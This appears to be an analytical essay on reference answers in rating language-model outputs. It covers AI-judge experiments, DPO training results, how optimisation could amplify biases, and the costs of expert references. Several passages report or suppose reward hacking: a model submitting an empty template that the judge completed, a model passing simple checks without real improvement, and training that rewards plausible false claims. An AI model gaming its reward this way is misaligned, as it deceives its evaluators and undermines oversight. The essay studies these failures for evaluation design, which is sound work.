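Shi and colleagues trained models on judgments made with references, but the judges were AI models. Adding a reference raised the 11 judges' agreement with human choices by about five points. The prompt told the judge to check facts against the reference and compare how closely each response matched it. In two older prompts that gave less guidance on using the reference, adding one raised agreement by only about two points.

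The two weakest judges gained the most, rising from 61.2% to 69.6% and from 63.7% to 73.2%. The strongest rose from 85.6% to 85.9%, and one judge got slightly worse.

The judges also agreed with each other more often, 81.4% of the time instead of 76.6%. This rise of about five points isn't separate evidence for references, because more accurate judges tend to agree more. If their mistakes were independent, the gain in accuracy alone would have raised agreement by about six points.

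Adding more references improved the judges' accuracy only slightly, from 81.4% with one reference to 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five. The judges made a separate decision with each reference and then took a majority vote. The references came from different AI models, which may share some mistakes.

Shi and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 60,000 instructions, using responses from the stronger model DeepSeek-V3 as references. Each model first learned to imitate the references. It then wrote five new responses to each instruction and compared every pair, with access to the reference. The researchers trained the model on the best and worst of the five using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response more likely without a separate reward model.

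The table shows scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a GPT-4-class model compares each response with one by GPT-4. The last four rows show alternative second steps, each starting from the model that had imitated the references.

| Training | Llama: AlpacaEval | Llama: Arena-Hard | Qwen: AlpacaEval | Qwen: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
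| Imitating the references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then rewarding shared words | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Then judging without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then judging with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Then using an existing reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Judging with references added 2.3 to 5.6 points over judging without them, and the smallest gain is within the margin of error. Imitating the references added 15 to 34 points. So in this study the references were more useful as examples to copy than as a standard for judging.

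Judging with better references didn't always produce a larger gain. With references from the weaker GPT-4o-mini, Llama gained only 1.8 points on AlpacaEval but 16.6 on Arena-Hard. Results this uneven are a reason not to rely on the exact size of any one gain.

The benchmarks also measure what an AI judge prefers, not how many claims are true, so the results can't show whether the models learned to make false claims that the references didn't cover.

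### What optimisation would favour

If human raters have correct references, training on their ratings should favour answers whose content agrees with the references. Zhou found, as did Wen and colleagues, that accuracy rose when the reward depended on the correct answer. Programs calculated those rewards, so extending the result to human raters is an inference. If a reference is wrong, the model will learn the mistake.

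Training may also favour the reference's structure and phrasing. Researchers have measured a modest bias of this kind among people rating translations, but its effect on a model trained on such ratings is an inference. Even a small bias can add up, because training repeatedly favours the highest-scoring answers. Suppose that

score = quality + 0.3 × similarity to the reference

and that quality and similarity vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. Similarity then accounts for only 8% of the variation in scores. Yet the highest-scoring of 16 answers will, on average, be 1.7 standard deviations better than a typical answer and 0.5 more similar to the reference.

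As the model improves and its answers differ less in quality, similarity to the reference has more influence on which answer scores highest. If the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.2 of its original value, the highest-scoring answer will be only 0.2 original standard deviations better than a typical one, but 1.5 standard deviations more similar to the reference. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a bias that hardly matters early in training could dominate later.

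Becoming more like the reference isn't necessarily harmful. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, rewarding words shared with the reference improved both models on both benchmarks, presumably because the references were much better than what the models wrote. Imitating the references would be harmful if they were poor, or if users needed a different kind of answer.

The third likely effect is more worrying because the raters can't detect it. Suppose two answers both say that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain because the air pressure is lower, but the second adds that pasta therefore cooks faster there. Pasta actually cooks more slowly, but the reference doesn't mention cooking. A rater who doesn't know this may prefer the second answer for its practical detail, and training would then encourage the model to add such claims whether or not they are true.

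This is also an inference, though Wen and colleagues' programming experiment is partly analogous. Its reward covered only two easy tests, and the model learned to pass simple checks without getting better at the full task. Telling raters to penalise anything outside the reference would discourage false additions, but would also teach the model to leave out useful facts.

An AI judge given the correct answer can be exploited in other ways. In *Debate as Reward* (2026), a model learned to submit an empty template, and the judge filled it in from the correct answer and gave it full marks.

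To detect these effects, a developer needs a check that isn't part of the reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rescores the same responses with three stronger AI judges and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. For ratings made with references, experts could check whole answers from before and after training, including claims that the references don't cover.

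### What the reward model doesn't see

In standard RLHF, raters' verdicts affect the model only through the reward model, which is given the question and answer but not the reference, unless the developer includes it. Suppose two answers about rising sea levels are identical except that one gives 50–140 cm and the other 15–40 cm. A rater with the reference passes the first and fails the second. A reward model without the reference is trained to predict both verdicts, but if it hasn't learned the right range, it will probably give the two answers similar scores.

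Ratings made with references could still improve such a reward model. If raters stop approving confident falsehoods, the model should learn to give less weight to confidence, though that alone wouldn't let it identify which new claims are true.

Wen and colleagues' task-specific setup had this gap between rater and reward model. Its reward model was trained on people's verdicts from an earlier study. According to Chandna and colleagues, the judges in that study had aids such as debates between models and a tool that verified quotations. The reward model had neither, and it didn't have the passage. Training against it produced the highest rater error of the three setups, although the shortened passages probably contributed.

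A developer can close the gap by giving the reward model each question's reference, both when it learns from the ratings and when it later scores new answers. One reference per question is enough, no matter how many answers the model writes, but every question used in training needs one.

DPO avoids the gap by training directly on the verdicts, but it can use only judged answers. Comparing every pair among five responses takes ten judgments per instruction, so Shi and colleagues needed 600,000. That is feasible for an AI judge, but hardly for people who have to read a reference each time.

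## What do references cost, and when are they worth it?

A reference costs developers the same however many answers raters compare with it. An expert has to write it, a second expert should check it independently, and someone has to update it when the facts change. For example, *SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025) quotes a test question about where this year's EMNLP, an annual conference on language processing, takes place. A reference for that question stays correct for a year at most.

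Raters also have to read the reference every time they rate an answer, but they may save time by not having to look things up.

### The cost per graded answer

The basic calculation is

cost per graded answer = (references per question × cost of one reference) ÷ answers per question + cost of one rating

Suppose each question has one reference, which costs $60 to write and check, and a rating costs $2. These prices are invented.

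| Answers per question | Reference cost per answer | Total per graded answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $30.00 | $32.00 |
| 20 | $3.00 | $5.00 |
| 200 | $0.30 | $2.30 |

This is why references are easier to justify for a fixed benchmark than for preference data. A benchmark puts the same questions to every new model, so the number of answers per question keeps growing. Developers usually collect preference data on new prompts, often with only two responses to each. They could have the model write 20 responses per prompt, but a model probably learns less from 20 answers to one question than from 20 answers to different questions.

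A reference also changes the cost of a rating. If a rater earns $24 an hour and spends five minutes on an answer, three of them searching the web, the rating costs $2. A short reference that takes a minute to read and replaces the search cuts this to $1.20. A $60 reference would then pay for itself after 75 ratings, even if it didn't improve the verdicts. But a long reference that adds three minutes and doesn't replace the search raises the cost to $3.20.

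Correcting a faulty reference can cost more than writing it, because raters have to judge the answers again. Re-rating 200 answers to one question at $2 each costs $400. If one reference in ten is faulty and a $20 check would find half of the faults, the check saves an average of 5% of $400, or $20, so it breaks even on re-rating costs alone. With only two answers per question, it would save 20 cents on average, and the developer would need another reason to pay for it, such as avoiding the harm of training on wrong ratings.

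### What experts' time costs

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually complete figures for professional work. Experts in 44 occupations set tasks from their own jobs and supplied finished work for each. For the 220 tasks in the main comparison, the work took an average of 404 minutes and would cost $361 at median US wages. Grading took 109 minutes, or $86, the first time an expert graded a task. The dollar figures are estimates, not what the experts were paid, and the researchers say that people this experienced would probably cost more. The averages combine health care with the other occupations, so they don't give a separate cost for medicine.

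Graders compared the human's work with a model's without knowing which was which, so the human's work wasn't strictly a reference, but it still shows what a reference of that kind would cost. Seven models each did every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 63 comparisons per task. The human's work cost about $6 per comparison. Each task also went through an average of five reviews, whose cost Patwardhan and colleagues don't give. Even at $86 per review, the total would be about $13 per comparison, far less than the grading cost.

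A developer can sometimes buy a reference that already exists. For *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), raters compared AI work on freelance projects with a human's version, which they knew was the reference. The human versions had taken 28.9 hours and cost $633 on average, though half had cost $200 or less. Freelancers sold the researchers copies of this past work for an average of $41. Only 207 of the 550 projects collected this way survived review. If the researchers paid for all 550, each usable project cost about $110, plus the cost of review. This is still cheap, but it works only for tasks that someone has already done.

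An hour of a lawyer's work on a reference could cost anywhere from $15 to $1,000. Two Chinese lawyers with master's degrees earned $15 an hour for their work on *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal consultations, and law students earned $7. Korean legal experts working on *KoBLEX* (2025) earned about $30 an hour. *JudgmentBench* valued US lawyers' time at $125 an hour if they came through a data company and $1,000 if they came from its partner law firms, although many of them worked for free. A developer who needs references on US law can't simply hire lawyers in China.

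Detailed rubrics can take longer to prepare than many references. For *ProfBench* (2025), experts with PhDs, MBAs or equivalent experience spent 10 to 20 hours per task writing the question and 15 to 60 criteria, then marking three models' responses. At the roughly $54 an hour implied by the figures in *GDPval*, that would cost $540 to $1,080 per task. The experts on the Korean project, by contrast, needed less than two minutes per item, because a model had already drafted the questions and answers.

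Liu and colleagues kept preparation time per graded summary low by reusing their references. They spent about 150 hours splitting 2,500 reference summaries into lists of facts, or two to five minutes for each. That doesn't include writing the reference summaries, which already existed. Raters then used the lists to grade about 22,000 summaries, so preparation took about 25 seconds per graded summary. Online workers received $0.15 to $0.55 for each summary they rated, at a rate meant to equal $12 an hour, so one rating took between 45 seconds and about three minutes. Preparing the lists therefore took less time than the rating.

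Independent checking takes a good deal of extra time. For *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark for searching text and images, labelling a question took 10 minutes and validating the label took another four, an increase of 40%. *Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations* (2023) suggests that the cost of finding more errors rises faster than the number found. If so, a first check is better value than a second or third, unless mistakes would have very serious consequences.

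Higher-quality references can still be worth paying for. Zouhar and Bojar (2024), in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, found that better references made automatic scores of individual translations agree more closely with human scores. They also considered how to spend a fixed budget, which can buy a few excellent references or more ordinary ones, and found that mixing references of different quality helped. These results are for automatic metrics, not human raters.

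### Cheaper substitutes

Each substitute saves money in a different place and misses different errors.

| Substitute | Where it saves money | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Model's draft, checked by an expert | Less writing | Plausible mistakes that the expert overlooks |
| Rubric | No complete answer to write | False claims and good points that no criterion covers |
| Source alone | No writing | Errors that raters miss in a long or difficult text |
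| References for a sample of questions | Most of the writing | Wrong verdicts on all the other questions |
| More raters, no references | All of the writing | Errors that people without expertise rarely notice |

**A model's draft.** The Korean experts received about $75 for 80 items drafted by GPT-4o, or about 94 cents per item. They revised 20 and evaluated 60. In translation, *Beyond Human-Only* (2024) assumes that correcting a machine's draft costs about 60% as much as translating from scratch. Corrected versions of the best machine translations ranked in the top quality group for both language pairs tested. Translators can check a draft against the source, but a lawyer can't research a difficult point in two minutes and may approve a draft that sounds right, as the students who reviewed grammar labels did. Planting mistakes in some drafts would show how often this happens.

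Long rubrics also make rating more expensive. To test the AI judges in *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of long research reports, PhD-level annotators checked 12 reports against an average of 308 criteria each, or 3,695 report-criterion pairs in total. Two people judged each pair independently, and a third settled disagreements. By comparison, an AI judge costs 27 cents per report.

Rubrics can also be a poor guide to overall quality. In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers assessed legal work that a model had written at three intended levels of quality. Scoring one piece with a rubric took a median of 4.73 minutes, and comparing two pieces without a rubric took 1.92. Lawyers favoured the piece meant to be better in 67% of comparisons, while rubric scores favoured it 54% of the time, barely better than chance. But about two-thirds of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length,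 so the lawyers may have been partly rewarding longer work. Mazeika and colleagues also found rubrics inadequate in early trials, because work could satisfy every criterion and still fall short of professional standards.

Some rubrics in effect contain a reference answer, which needs the same checking and updating as a separate one. For *LifeSearch* (2026), experts wrote criteria that specified the figures, units, dates and acceptable margins, so that nobody would have to search the web while grading. The tasks average 19.8 criteria each.

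Showing raters only the source avoids the cost of writing a reference, but every rater has to read the source. If that takes ten minutes and raters earn $24 an hour, it adds $4 to each rating. A $60 reference that made the reading unnecessary would be cheaper after 15 ratings.

An AI judge can do the searching instead. The system in *SAGE* writes a search query, summarises what it finds, notes what is still missing and searches again before giving a verdict. Badshah and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of three graduate researchers who had reference answers. The table shows Cohen's kappa for answers by GPT-4o mini, which also served as the judge in the first two rows.

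| Judge | Ambiguous questions | Questions combining several facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, no search | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o mini, with search | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4, with the reference | 0.70 | 0.77 |

So searching made up for most or all of the loss from not having a reference, although the last row uses a different judge. The questions come from public collections, and a search engine can find most of the answers. Searching is less promising for specialist questions whose answers aren't online. In a review of 100 cases where the system disagreed with the researchers, it had misunderstood the question in 23 and found incomplete evidence in 15.

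**References for a sample.** A developer with 1,000 questions could buy references for 100 chosen at random, which would cost $6,000 instead of $60,000 at the earlier price. Raters first judge every answer without a reference. The developer then uses the 100 references to find out how often they were wrong, and corrects the overall result:

accuracy = (approval rate − false-approval rate) ÷ (1 − false-approval rate − false-rejection rate)

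If raters approve 70% of all answers, and in the sample they approve 40% of wrong answers and reject 10% of correct ones, the model's accuracy is (0.70 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40 − 0.10), or 60%.

This corrects the average but not the verdict on any particular answer, so it is much better suited to measuring a model than to training one. It is also imprecise. If 40 of the 100 sampled answers are wrong, the 40% false-approval rate has a margin of error of about 15 points. The developer also has to repeat the estimate for each model, because raters may approve more wrong answers from a more persuasive one.

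The $60 for one reference could instead pay for 30 more ratings at $2 each. That is 15 more per answer if the question has two answers, but less than one per answer if it has 200. Extra raters help when mistakes come from carelessness, but not when none of the raters know the subject. *Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations* found laypeople less able to notice even critical mistakes, and recommends using only very experienced translators for quality assurance.

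### Replacing the raters instead

Developers can also save on the ratings. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, tested five ways of having an AI model grade written answers. The simplest method put the instructions, rubric, question and answer into a single prompt, and it generally did best. More elaborate methods, such as having a model rewrite the rubric or split it into weighted criteria, often made the grades worse.

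The researchers compared GPT-4.1, using this method, with non-experts who had the same rubrics. Three administrative assistants each graded 47 school essays, and three research assistants with little training in biology graded 48 answers to advanced biology questions. Expert grades served as the standard.

| | Non-expert: time and cost | GPT-4.1: time and cost | GPT-4.1's average error compared with non-experts' |
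|---|---|---|---|
| 47 essays | 5 hours, $300 | 10 seconds, $0.19 | 3 points lower |
| 48 biology answers | 4 hours, $240 | 16 seconds, $0.16 | 1.5 points lower, not significant |

The errors are percentages of the grading scale, after allowing for differences between graders. GPT-4.1 therefore matched or beat the non-experts at less than a thousandth of the cost. That ratio depends on paying people $60 an hour. At the rate of about $16 that the researchers give for a crowdworking platform, the essays would cost $80 and the AI would be about 420 times cheaper. (The study says 726 times, which doesn't follow from its own prices.)

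The comparison used only three people per task, so it is weak evidence about non-experts in general, and school students wrote the essays, not AI models. It also leaves out the cost of the standard. Experts had already written the rubrics, and Dev and colleagues point out that anyone who wanted to check the AI grader and had no existing expert grades would have to pay for some.

When ratings are cheap, the reference makes up a larger share of the total cost. Grading with GPT-4.1 cost about 0.4 cents per essay. At that rate, if a $60 reference were used to grade 200 answers, each graded answer would cost about 30 cents, 99% of it for the reference. An AI judge makes it affordable to grade many more answers with each reference, but someone still has to make sure the reference is correct.

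AI graders are less dependable on complex work. The grader trained for *GDPval* agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for expert graders. Mazeika and colleagues judged that AI couldn't yet evaluate the freelance projects at all, although models have improved a lot since 2025.

### A rule for choosing

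A reference is worth buying if

reference cost per answer < saving in rating time per answer + (wrong verdicts avoided per answer × cost of a wrong verdict)

Suppose a reference saves no time but prevents one wrong verdict in every five answers, and a wrong verdict costs the developer $10. The reference then saves $2 per answer, so a $60 reference is worthwhile for a question with more than 30 answers. If a wrong verdict costs $200, as it might when the answers are about drug doses, two answers are enough. The cost of a wrong verdict is hard to estimate, but a rough estimate is better than treating it as zero.

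References should be the default for **short factual answers**. They are cheap to write, and raters who don't know the subject gain most from them. A $5 reference with the same $2 benefit per answer pays for itself after three answers, so it can make sense even for preference data. The reference should list acceptable alternatives, and the date if the answer can change. The main exception is a question that will be used only once and that a rater can reliably look up in a minute.

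When many models will give long factual answers to the same questions, a developer should pay for a list of the essential facts, with figures and acceptable margins, and link each fact to the relevant passage in the source. Experts should also check a random sample of whole answers, because the list won't cover every claim. For new prompts, a full reference is usually too expensive. Raters can work from the source instead, and references for a random sample of prompts can show how much they miss. Where a mistake could hurt someone, a better compromise is a reference drafted by a model, provided an expert has time to verify it.

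When a task has many good answers, a single reference is usually a poor use of money as a standard for overall quality. It is better to pay people who know the field to compare the answers, and give them a short list of facts that must be right and advice that would be dangerous. A finished example can still help raters judge whether work is good enough to accept. Mazeika and colleagues asked raters whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work, and whether it met the brief as well as the human's. Raters agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, and a design that looked nothing like the human's could still pass.
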